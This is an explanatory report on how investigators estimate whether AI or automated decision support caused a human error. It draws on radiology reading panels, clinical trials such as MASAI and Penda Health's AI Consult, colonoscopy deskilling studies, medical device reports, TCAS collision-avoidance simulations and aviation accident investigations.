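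These estimates are imprecise because each group had only 20 people. The 95% interval runs from about 19% to 64% for the baseline, from about 56% to 94% for the error rate with the tool, and from about 11% to 72% for the minimum probability of causation. If the advice made no difference, a gap this large between the groups would occur about 2% of the time. So there is fairly good evidence that the advice made this error more common, but not that it is more than 50% likely to have caused the radiologist's error.

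More people would help, but slowly. With 100 radiologists in each group and the same percentages, the interval for the minimum would still run from about 35% to 61%. A small panel is more useful when the results are lopsided:

| Errors without the advice | Errors with the advice | Minimum probability of causation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 94% | 100% |
| 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 50% | 75% |
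| 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 5% | 11% |

In the top row, the 95% interval for the minimum starts at about 57%, so 40 people are enough to show that the advice probably caused the error. In the bottom row, nearly everyone misses the bleed with or without the advice. Even if both true error rates were at the low ends of their intervals, 68% and 75%, the maximum would be only 42%. A re-decision can therefore show either that a tool probably caused an error or that it probably didn't, which average error rates rarely can.

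The definition of an error can change the result. Suppose that 4 of the 12 unaided radiologists who did not miss the bleed wrote only "possible bleed, suggest another scan", and that nobody in the aided group wrote this. If the investigator counts those reports as errors, the baseline rises from 8 to 12 of 20 and the minimum falls from 50% to 25%. An investigator who defines an error after seeing the reports is in effect choosing between these results.

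Because everyone reads the same scan, investigators don't have to match cases by how thin the bleed is or whether the scan was read at night. But radiologists still differ in skill, and the 40% describes a typical member of the panel. If the radiologist on duty was unusually good at finding thin bleeds, she was less likely to miss this one without the software, and the software is more likely to have caused the miss. Her past results on similar scans would help show how good she was.

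### Nurses with right and wrong advice

Researchers at Ohio State University ran a similar comparison on a much larger scale. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. A good rating was high for patients who went on to need emergency attention and low for those who did not.

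The study compared four conditions: no AI, a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, and the prediction and notes together. The researchers chose cases on which the AI ranged from very accurate to badly wrong.

Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference, so showing people the relevant vital signs did not protect them from misleading predictions. The notes alone had a similar but weaker effect.

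The AI did poorly on some cases that participants handled easily without its help. When participants saw a misleading prediction, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. An investigator therefore can't assume that a case the AI got wrong would also have been hard for a person.

Morey and colleagues also found that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They suggest that the predictions changed how participants thought about the patients, and do not think that laziness or deliberate reliance on the AI explains the results. If they are right, a nurse who says afterwards that she assessed the patient for herself may be telling the truth, even if the prediction influenced her.

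The percentages measure changes in the quality of the ratings, not in the number of errors, so they do not give a probability of causation. To estimate that probability, the researchers would need to define an error, such as a concern rating below 5 for a patient who was about to need emergency attention, and count how many participants made it in each condition. The study also included very few licensed nurses, so its figures may not apply to experienced staff.

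### What a panel leaves out

The radiologist on duty may have been nine hours into a night shift, with a trauma patient waiting. Her peers may read the scan during the day, when they are rested. They may take less care because they know no patient will suffer if they are wrong, or more care because somebody is checking their work.

These differences matter mainly if they change the two groups' error rates in different proportions, which they may. Suppose tired radiologists would miss the bleed 60% of the time alone and 90% with the advice. The minimum probability of causation would then be 33%, compared with 50% in the rested panel. If fatigue instead mainly made people rely more on the software, the rates might be 45% and 95%, and the minimum would be 53%. Running the panel at the end of real night shifts would partly solve this problem.

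Another option is to make the peers believe the case is real. MPL Association's *Bias in Radiology Litigation* describes a "sub-rosa" approach, which disguises the disputed scan as a routine current one. This recreates ordinary working conditions better than an announced exercise, but it deceives the staff and takes time from real patients. A hospital would need the staff's general consent in advance and a way to withdraw their reports on the scan before anyone acted on them.

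A panel of individuals also leaves out the colleagues who might have caught the error. Suppose a second doctor checks every scan and catches half of the misses when there is no AI result, but only a fifth when the AI has reported "normal", because the second doctor sees that result too. Of every 100 scans like this one, radiologists without the AI result would miss 40, and 20 of those misses would reach the patient. With the AI result, they would miss 80, and 64 would reach the patient. The minimum probability of causation is then 69% for an error that reaches the patient, compared with 50% for the first reading. If a team made the original decision, the investigator should therefore test teams, as aviation investigators can with whole crews in flight simulators.

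Some cases are hard to disguise. The MPL Association considers blinding impractical in most malpractice disputes because of the nature of medical records, but regards radiology as an exception because the scan is usually available to read again. An investigator can remove later entries from a record, but peers may still recognise a case that has been in the news. A less familiar case with the same features and the same kind of wrong advice may then be better, although the result will be less relevant if the match is poor.

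## Clinical decision support: missed diagnoses and wrong treatments

A hospital that can't assemble a panel will usually look for a published error rate as its human baseline. Published rates range from below 0.2% to above 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error and the total they divided by.

### How researchers count clinical errors

Suppose a radiologist misses a small bleed and the patient recovers without treatment. Whether a study counts this miss depends on its method.

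A *second reading*, in which another radiologist rereads a sample of scans, would probably find the error. But when the two readers disagree, researchers need further evidence to show which one was right. In a *record review*, physicians read patients' notes and look for mistakes. They would probably miss this case, because the scan was reported as normal and the patient went home well. A *trigger tool* searches records for signs of trouble, such as an unplanned return within three days or a dose of an antidote, and sends only those records to reviewers. This patient's record contains no such signs. An *autopsy* can establish what was wrong with a patient better than any of these methods, but this patient is alive.

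Record reviews and trigger tools tend to miss errors that did no visible harm. Autopsies can overstate how common missed diagnoses are. If doctors request autopsies mainly for puzzling deaths, the share that reveal a missed diagnosis will be much higher than the share of all patients who had one. These rates are not interchangeable, and an investigator should use one only if the incident would have counted as an error under the same method.

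Another way to estimate human error in breast screening is to wait for *interval cancers*, which appear after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016, when screening found only about 70% to 72% of cancers even though two radiologists read each mammogram.

Many of the remaining cancers were not reading errors, because some tumours are invisible on the mammogram or grow afterwards. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) had radiologists reread the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and they found visible signs in 37 (31%). *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* classed 8 of 46 interval cancers (17%) as missed on a newer, three-dimensional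 kind of mammogram. Another 10 showed slight but significant signs, and counting those as misses would raise the figure to 39%. The reviewers in both studies knew that a cancer had appeared, so hindsight probably raised both figures.

AI decision support cannot cause a radiologist to miss a tumour that is invisible on the mammogram. If every radiologist working alone would have read the mammogram as normal, the human baseline miss rate for that case is 100% and the probability of causation is zero.

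### A mammography trial with an unaided group

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

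In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and supported the radiologists in reading it. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The main error that Gommers and colleagues counted was an interval cancer, which they define as one diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. HealthDay (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, gives the other results:

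| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the relative risk is roughly 0.65 to 1.2. Gommers and colleagues conclude only that AI-supported screening was not inferior.

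The rate of interval cancers per 1,000 women is a safer comparison than the share of cancers found at screening (81% versus 74%), although epocrates reports that the difference in shares was statistically significant. The two percentages have different denominators. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, which brings the total, including interval cancers, to about 8 per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 in the other group. The trial assigned women at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of tumours. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced only after the two years, or never. Finding them raises the share found at screening without preventing any interval cancer during the trial.

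Based on these results, the minimum probability that AI-supported screening caused a given interval cancer is zero. But the trial both added the software and removed the second radiologist from most mammograms, so it doesn't show how often one radiologist without AI would have missed the same cancers.

It also averages over all scores, and the women most at risk from the new procedure are those whose cancers scored below 10. Researchers could run the same software on the stored mammograms of the unaided group, identify the cancers that would have scored below 10, and count how many of them two radiologists found.

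The software would have to be the same version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product on cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of them, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, about 13% of these cancers would have had only one reader with the older version, about twice the share with the newer one.

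### An AI consultation tool in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 of these clinics. At each clinic, a randomly chosen half of the officers had AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

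AI Consult reads the notes as the officer types them. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

To count errors, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored each diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main study period, March and April 2025, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. The first two rows below are calculated from those reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. The other rows list specific faults the physicians noted.

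| Share of visits with | No AI Consult | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic error | 34.5% | 29.0% |
| A treatment error | 57% | 49% |
| A main diagnosis that was probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Inappropriate medication | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Unjustified tests | 13.9% | 15.8% |

The increase in unjustified tests was within chance.

The treatment error rate of 57% counts errors whether or not they harmed the patient. For example, an antibiotic without a documented reason scored 1, but most people who take an unnecessary antibiotic come to no obvious harm. The physicians also often disagreed about what was an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. They saw only the notes, which were longer when officers had AI Consult, so some of the improvement may have been in what officers wrote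 down rather than in the care they gave.

Staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group and five about the others, although the AI group had lower error rates, so the reports alone would have given a different impression. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the advice created a new risk. In three of the seven, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course, such as avoiding a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Those look like errors that the tool left uncorrected, since it didn't change what the officer did.

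The study also recorded what AI Consult would have displayed to the officers who didn't have it. In one case, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer without the tool. AI Consult had produced several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but nobody could see them. An investigator of such a case knows what the tool would have advised, but still has to estimate whether the officer would have followed it.

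These hidden records could also show whether a green tick is falsely reassuring. Among visits where the tool's final response on the diagnosis was green, the physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5%. That figure combines officers who saw the tick with officers who didn't. Comparing the two groups by final colour would be misleading, because officers with the tool could turn a red alert green by correcting the problem. A better comparison would use visits where the first response was green, before the tool had prompted any change to the diagnosis.

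### From errors to harm

A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They recorded a *treatment failure* if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who didn't know which group the patient was in judged each case.

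Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. An investigator who used these raw counts would calculate a minimum probability of causation of 7%. But the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, which would reduce the minimum probability to zero. Both results are uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

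In the two Penda studies, about a third of visits under ordinary care without AI involved a diagnostic error, but only 2% of patients had a treatment failure. An investigator needs the diagnostic error rate when explaining a wrong diagnosis and the treatment failure rate when explaining a hospital admission.

Even this trial was too small to measure effects on rare harms. It was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients. There were 33 such events, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

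### When the advice is wrong

All these results average over good and bad advice, whereas an investigation usually begins with bad advice. In the second Penda trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Even if those 42 had caused many officers to make errors, the effect would barely show among the other 958. The trial also switched off AI Consult for the unaided officers, so it had no comparison set of visits in which the tool would have given bad advice but the officer did not see it.

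Researchers can create such a set by choosing cases with known answers and attaching wrong advice to some of them. One group reads the cases with the advice and another reads them without it. The results for the wrong-advice cases are more relevant to an incident than average accuracy is because, as in the earlier example of 10,000 cases, a tool can reduce errors overall while causing many where its advice is wrong. The nursing study described earlier had a similar design but used cases that the AI had got wrong instead of planting wrong advice.

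Studies that use planted advice may understate how easily the real software misleads people. If a third of the advice is wrong, readers may soon stop trusting it. Invented mistakes may also be easier to spot than the ones the software makes.

Interval cancers are a source of real mistakes. In *Missed and true interval cancers*, the AI marked the wrong place in 11 of the 46 cases. A hospital could build a reading set from mammograms like these, as long as it included only tumours that someone could have seen.

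### Whether clinicians lose skill by using AI

The unaided error rate can change once a tool arrives, a problem called baseline drift. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published evidence of it from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor withdraws the camera. They studied only examinations done *without* the software, before and after Polish centres began to use it routinely.

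*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports adenoma detection rates for colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward.

These are detection rates, not error rates, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma. If 40% had one in both periods, doctors missed 29% of those patients before and 44% after. If the share of patients with adenomas fell between the periods, the doctors may have lost less skill than that increase suggests, or none.

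This before-and-after comparison has the usual weakness that the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. Whatever determined which examinations were done without the software after it arrived may also have made them atypical. Detection rates can differ greatly between groups of patients. In the Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in about 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier growths or cancer, but in 16% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease.

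Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of that size:

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

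After adjustment for differences between patients, detection did not change significantly from the first period to the last in either group. This doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes odds of detection up to 24% lower, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period.

Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors' unaided work while the same doctors were using the software for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues looked at it after the software had gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

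If so, a hospital that switches its software off after an incident and then measures unaided performance may get a misleadingly good result. A doctor whose software failed on the day of the incident might have done worse than the same doctor a few months after giving it up.

Using a decision support tool can also lower clinicians' unaided error rate. At Penda, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who used it, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those who didn't. Korom and colleagues think the officers who used it learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. If so, comparing those officers with colleagues who had never used AI Consult would overstate how often they would have erred with it switched off.

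### Why device reports can't supply an error rate

American regulators collect reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. The paper reports that 73% didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, but its own counts come to 65%. Among reports about medical devices in general, fewer lacked the date (22%) or the occupation (13%). Without a date, an investigator can't tell which version of the software was running.

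The categories are unreliable too. Both reports classed as deaths concerned a blood glucose monitor, and both indicated that the device was not involved. In another case, a heart analysis was wrongly negative and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, but the database lists the event as an injury.

More fundamentally, the database doesn't record how often people used each device. The 275 reports about the glucose monitor would be alarming if it had a thousand users, but not if it had taken a hundred million readings. Fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, which may partly reflect how diligently their makers report.

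Even with a complete count of uses, the database could not provide a human baseline for comparison, because a radiologist who misses a bleed without software has no device to report.

### One missed cancer, from the record to the calculation

Suppose that a 58-year-old woman has a screening mammogram. The software scores it 6 out of 10 and marks nothing. Under the programme's rules, a score below 10 means that only one radiologist reads the mammogram. He sees the score and reports the mammogram as clear. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, which turns out to be cancer. Before the programme bought the software, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a meeting decided whether to recall a woman if either of them was concerned. (The case is invented.)

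The investigator first confirms which version of the software was running, and finds that a copy gives the stored mammogram the same score of 6. Two specialists who know where the tumour appeared can see a faint distortion there. The cancer was therefore not invisible, but their opinion can't show how many radiologists would have noticed it. The investigator then lists the figures that would help:

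| Figure | Does the hospital have it? |
|---|---|
| The software's version, score and display | Yes, if it kept them |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women since the software arrived | Only after a two-year wait, and with data from a cancer registry |
| The same rate under the old procedure | Yes, but for earlier years and different women |
| How the software would have scored cancers from those years | Not until someone runs it on the old mammograms |
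| How often one radiologist without AI would miss this cancer | No |
| How often the old meeting dismissed a concern that proved to be cancer | Perhaps, in its minutes |
| What this radiologist would have reported without seeing the score | No |

Overall interval cancer rates are the easiest to get but the least useful here. If they resemble those in MASAI, they give a minimum of zero for the average interval cancer, which is little help in assessing a visible cancer that the software scored too low.

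A blinded re-decision can supply the rate for one radiologist. The investigator hides the mammogram in a set of 40 and sends the set to 40 radiologists elsewhere. The mammogram is reported as clear by 11 of the 20 who read it without AI and by 15 of the 20 who see the AI's score of 6. The minimum probability that the score caused the miss is (75 − 55)/75, or 27%, and the maximum is 60%. With so few readers, the 95% interval for the minimum runs from zero to about 54%, so this is weak evidence that the score caused the miss.

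The unaided readers probably also did better than they would have in ordinary screening, because their set of 40 contained two cancers (1 in 20), whereas fewer than 1 in 100 women in MASAI had cancer.

Adopting the software also meant dropping the second radiologist. If the investigator picks two of the 20 unaided readers at random, the chance that both reported the mammogram as clear is 29%. With that as the baseline, the minimum for the whole change in procedure is (75 − 29)/75, or 61%.

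But that calculation assumes that the old meeting would have recalled the woman whenever either radiologist was concerned. If the meeting dismissed a quarter of such concerns, the old procedure would have missed this cancer 47% of the time, and the minimum would be 38%. The minimum stays above 50% only if the meeting dismissed fewer than about one in eight concerns. The investigator should therefore look for the minutes and count how often the meeting dismissed a faint distortion that later proved to be cancer.

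## Aviation: collision warnings, automation failures and simulator tests

Most aviation research on human baselines concerns conventional automation, such as autopilots and warnings that follow fixed rules, rather than machine learning. The line between the two is not sharp. TCAS follows fixed rules, but ACAS Xa, its intended successor, looks up its advice in tables that a computer optimised in advance with a method related to reinforcement learning, in which software learns to maximise a reward. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve counts both as AI under the European aviation regulator's broad definition and points out that a pilot would notice little difference.

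The aviation evidence is therefore a fairly good guide to how people respond to a machine's advice, but a weaker guide to how a machine-learning system's advice goes wrong.

### Flying the same encounter with and without the warning

Engineers can simulate the same encounter with and without a collision warning, then count the near-collisions that the warning resolved, left unresolved or induced. *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 6.04a* (Drumm, 1996) applied this method to about two million encounters between pairs of aircraft.

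In one pattern, named after an incident in Seattle, a warning can induce a near-collision. One aircraft was climbing and the other descending, and both crews intended to level off 1,000 feet apart. TCAS had no information about these plans, so it projected that both aircraft would keep going and advised the crews to cross each other's altitude. In some simulations both pilots followed this advice correctly and passed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Without TCAS they would have levelled off safely. The revised version that Drumm tested resolved every encounter of this type.

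Drumm's counts don't show how often such things happen, because the simulated manoeuvres were timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS. Estimating frequencies requires encounters in realistic proportions. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) generated 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of American airspace. Lincoln Laboratory had built the model from nine months of radar data containing 393,077 real encounters. Without TCAS, about 3 in 1,000 simulated encounters ended in a near-collision.

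Engineers call the relative risk of a near-collision the *risk ratio*. The table below shows the results for version 7.1 with TCAS on both aircraft. The first three columns are percentages of the near-collisions expected without TCAS, and the last is calculated from them.

| | Risk ratio | Unresolved | Induced | Induced share of the near-collisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow the advice | 1.59% | 1.28% | 0.31% | 19% |
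| One crew ignores the advice | 9.61% | 5.34% | 4.27% | 44% |

In simulated encounters, TCAS reduces near-collisions by more than 90% even when one crew ignores it. An investigator with only the totals would calculate a minimum probability of causation of zero. But each encounter was simulated with and without TCAS, so the results also show what share of the remaining near-collisions TCAS induced. If one crew ignored its advice and a near-collision followed, there is a 44% chance that it would not have happened without TCAS, assuming that the incident resembles the simulated ones.

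Because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, the induced share is higher when one crew ignores the advice. TCAS may advise one crew to climb because it has advised the other to descend. If the second crew climbs instead, the first may climb into its path. On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided over Überlingen in Germany. The Tupolev's crew had obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was advising them to climb. Espindle and colleagues note that TCAS did not reverse its original advice, although a reversal might have prompted the crews to avoid the collision.

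Version 7.1 improved the rules for such reversals, and Espindle and colleagues compared it with version 7.0 and with no system. For encounters in which one crew ignores the advice, they estimated that version 7.1 would prevent 187 near-collisions per billion flight hours that version 7.0 would allow, but would allow about 6 that version 7.0 would prevent. The first figure is about 30 times the second, although the report's text gives the ratio as 3.7.

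The risk ratio also depends on the traffic. When Lincoln Laboratory ran version 7.1 on a model of European airspace, the ratio was 20.2% with one crew ignoring the advice, about twice the American figure. In the American model, 60% to 75% of aircraft in encounters were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one. TCAS predicts an aircraft's height less reliably when the aircraft is starting or stopping a climb. An investigator looking into a near-collision between climbing aircraft should therefore use a ratio for climbing aircraft.

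### Why 13.33% and 1.59% are not comparable

The 13.33% risk ratio that Billingsley and colleagues found for encounters with three aircraft is not directly comparable with the 1.59%, so the two figures don't show that a third aircraft makes TCAS eight times less effective. Only one aircraft carried TCAS in the three-aircraft study, whereas the 1.59% assumes that both aircraft have it and both crews follow its advisories. The version of TCAS was also different, and the 13.33% covers only the quarter of encounters in which TCAS had to deal with both threats together.

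Billingsley and colleagues provide better comparisons within their own study. If TCAS could have dealt with each threat separately, the ratio would have been 2.72%. One aircraft can't make two different manoeuvres at once, but this figure shows how much harder the third aircraft makes the problem. If TCAS had responded to only one of the two threats, the ratio would have been 71.77%. The system's actual ratio was about five times the first figure and a fifth of the second.

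They also counted near-collisions by type:

| | Resolved | Unresolved | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one other aircraft | 39,711 | 316 | 203 |
| With two other aircraft | 39,327 | 700 | 1,055 |

TCAS induced 39% of the near-collisions in two-aircraft encounters and 60% of those in three-aircraft encounters. These shares are rough, because the three-aircraft counts would give a risk ratio of only 4.4%, not the published 13.33%, so the published ratio must weight the encounters differently. An investigator therefore shouldn't quote 60% as the chance that TCAS caused a particular near-collision.

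### How the simulated pilot responds

The simulated pilot behind these ratios usually waits five seconds after the first warning and then accelerates the aircraft vertically at a quarter of gravity. Engineers may add a simulated pilot who ignores every warning, but real pilots' responses vary more than these two cases.

Stroeve simulated four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near-collision without a warning system. The simulated pilots varied in how quickly and strongly they responded, and in some versions they ignored some or all of the advice. Pilot behaviour typically contributed more to the remaining near-collisions than the flight paths or sensor errors did, and it mattered far more than whether the aircraft carried TCAS or ACAS Xa. Some of these results come from Stroeve's earlier paper, *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance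 Systems?* (2023).

A slow response can be worse than none. In one simulated encounter between two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded in the standard way. When one pilot ignored the advice, the system issued the other a climb instruction instead, and the aircraft passed 450 feet apart. When the first pilot responded slowly, the aircraft nearly collided. That pilot had only just acted on the first instruction when the system reversed it.

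Unlike the engineers, an investigator of a real incident has a flight recorder that shows what the crew did. Suppose an airliner climbs in response to a TCAS warning and passes 80 feet from another aircraft. The investigator can reproduce that flight without assuming a standard pilot, but needs assumptions to simulate the flight without the warning. If the other aircraft was about to level off 1,000 feet away, the investigator can simulate 1,000 versions with slightly different timing and altimeter errors. If 40 end in a near-collision, the chance that the warning caused the real one is about 96%. But if the radio recording suggests that the other crew had misheard the controller and meant to keep climbing, perhaps 700 would end in a near-collision, and the chance would be 30%.

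Stroeve also found a possible weakness specific to optimised systems. Engineers often simulate encounters with perfect altimeters and add the errors to the results afterwards. Including altimeter errors during the simulated encounters raised the estimated risk in those with horizontal turns by 5.6% for TCAS and by 63% for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the simulations they used to develop it. If so, simulations of the same kind could miss some of the near-collisions that ACAS Xa induces.

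### Thirteen earlier airspeed failures

When no simulation can reproduce an event well, investigators can look for other crews who faced the same problem. After the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed in 2009, investigators at BEA, the French air accident agency, asked whether another crew in the same position would have responded in the same way, a question known as the substitution test. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) tried to answer it partly by examining 13 earlier flights by Airbus A330s and A340s that had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. In all 13, as on the Rio flight, the autopilot disconnected without any action by the crew.

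Pilots learn a short set of actions, called *memory items*, for this failure. These actions include setting a particular nose angle and engine thrust, and they keep the aircraft safe while the crew look up the full procedure. BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews carried out the memory items or the full procedure. Yet every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and angles in which it can fly safely.

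The baseline therefore depends on which error the investigator counts:

| Error | Crews | Rates compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Did not carry out the memory items | 13 of 13 | Above 79% |
| Did not recognise that the speeds were unreliable | 4 of 13 | 9% to 61% |
| Left the flight envelope | 0 of 13 | Below 21% |

(The middle range is a 95% confidence interval. The other two are one-sided 95% limits.)

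Whether the Rio crew's error was unusual depends on which error they are blamed for. Nearly everyone else also didn't follow the procedure, but none of the 13 crews stalled the aircraft. Thirteen crews is a small sample, though. If one crew in five would lose control after this failure, there would still be about a 5% chance of 13 crews in a row getting through safely.

Whether missing the memory items was an error is also debatable. Airbus told crews to begin with them if the faulty readings affected the safety of the flight, and a crew in steady level flight might reasonably have decided that the readings didn't. BEA compared reports from 17 similar events, only two of which were among the 13, and found that some crews saw no use in the procedure. Others had trouble choosing a procedure because there were so many warnings. Many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation.

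BEA could study only flights for which it had crew reports, recorded flight data and a maintenance report. It knew of several others but lacked the information to include them. Requiring crew reports also ruled out any crash that killed the crew, so the zero in the last row is less reassuring than it looks.

BEA describes one of the flights it left out of its 13. On 12 November 2003, ice blocked at least two speed probes on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the control would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and the pilots responded by pushing the nose down hard. Over the four-minute sequence, the nose reached 13 degrees above the horizon, but the aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet. BEA excluded the flight because it had no crew report, and doesn't say whether the aircraft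 left its flight envelope. If it did, 1 of 14 flights would have left the envelope, and the data would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%.

The 13 flights can't supply an unaided baseline either, because all the crews were flying with much the same automation as the Rio crew. This matters for one piece of decision support, the *flight director*, which uses a pair of bars on the screen to show the pilot which way to steer. On the Rio flight the bars disappeared and came back several times. BEA reconstructed what they would have shown. For about ten seconds they were set to guide the pilot into a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. When the stall warning sounded at 2:10:51, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and they stayed that way for most of the next minute.

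This was wrong advice for an aircraft about to stall, and an investigator would want to know whether it led the pilot to keep pulling the nose up. An investigator can't tell from the 13 earlier flights, because the flight director stayed on or returned in all of them and BEA found no sign that any crew had switched it off. A simulator test could provide a comparison group by giving half the crews the same failure with the bars hidden.

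BEA simulated the aircraft without the pilot's inputs. It rolled gradually further to the left, but its nose angle and height changed little. The simulation covered less than a minute, because the model was not valid after the aircraft left its flight envelope. The result is good evidence that the pilot's inputs caused the climb, but it does not explain why the pilot made them.

### Turning back to LaGuardia in a simulator

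On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Investigators used simulator tests to examine whether he could have reached a runway. He was not following an AI recommendation, but the tests show how easily a replay can give the wrong baseline for human performance.

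NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) reports the results. The simulator reproduced the wind, weight and flight path as closely as possible. The investigators discarded 5 of 20 attempts to reach an airport because of poor data or malfunctions, which left 15:

| Runway | Landed after turning immediately |
|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 5 of 7 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 2 of 6 |
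| Teterboro, New Jersey | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 8 of 15 (53%) |

These pilots knew in advance that the engines would fail and what they were supposed to do, so they turned towards the airport at once. Sullenberger had to work out what had happened, how much thrust was left and where he could land. The investigators therefore also tried a return to runway 13 with a 35-second delay before the turn, and it failed.

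*"Miracle on the Hudson" Gets a Second Look* (CBS News, 2010) describes how the successful landings raised the question of whether Sullenberger had made the wrong call, and answers that he could not have made the decision in time. The safety board likewise concluded that the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival. Anyone who counted only the 8 successes in 15 would be judging Sullenberger with information he didn't have, a mistake closely related to hindsight bias.

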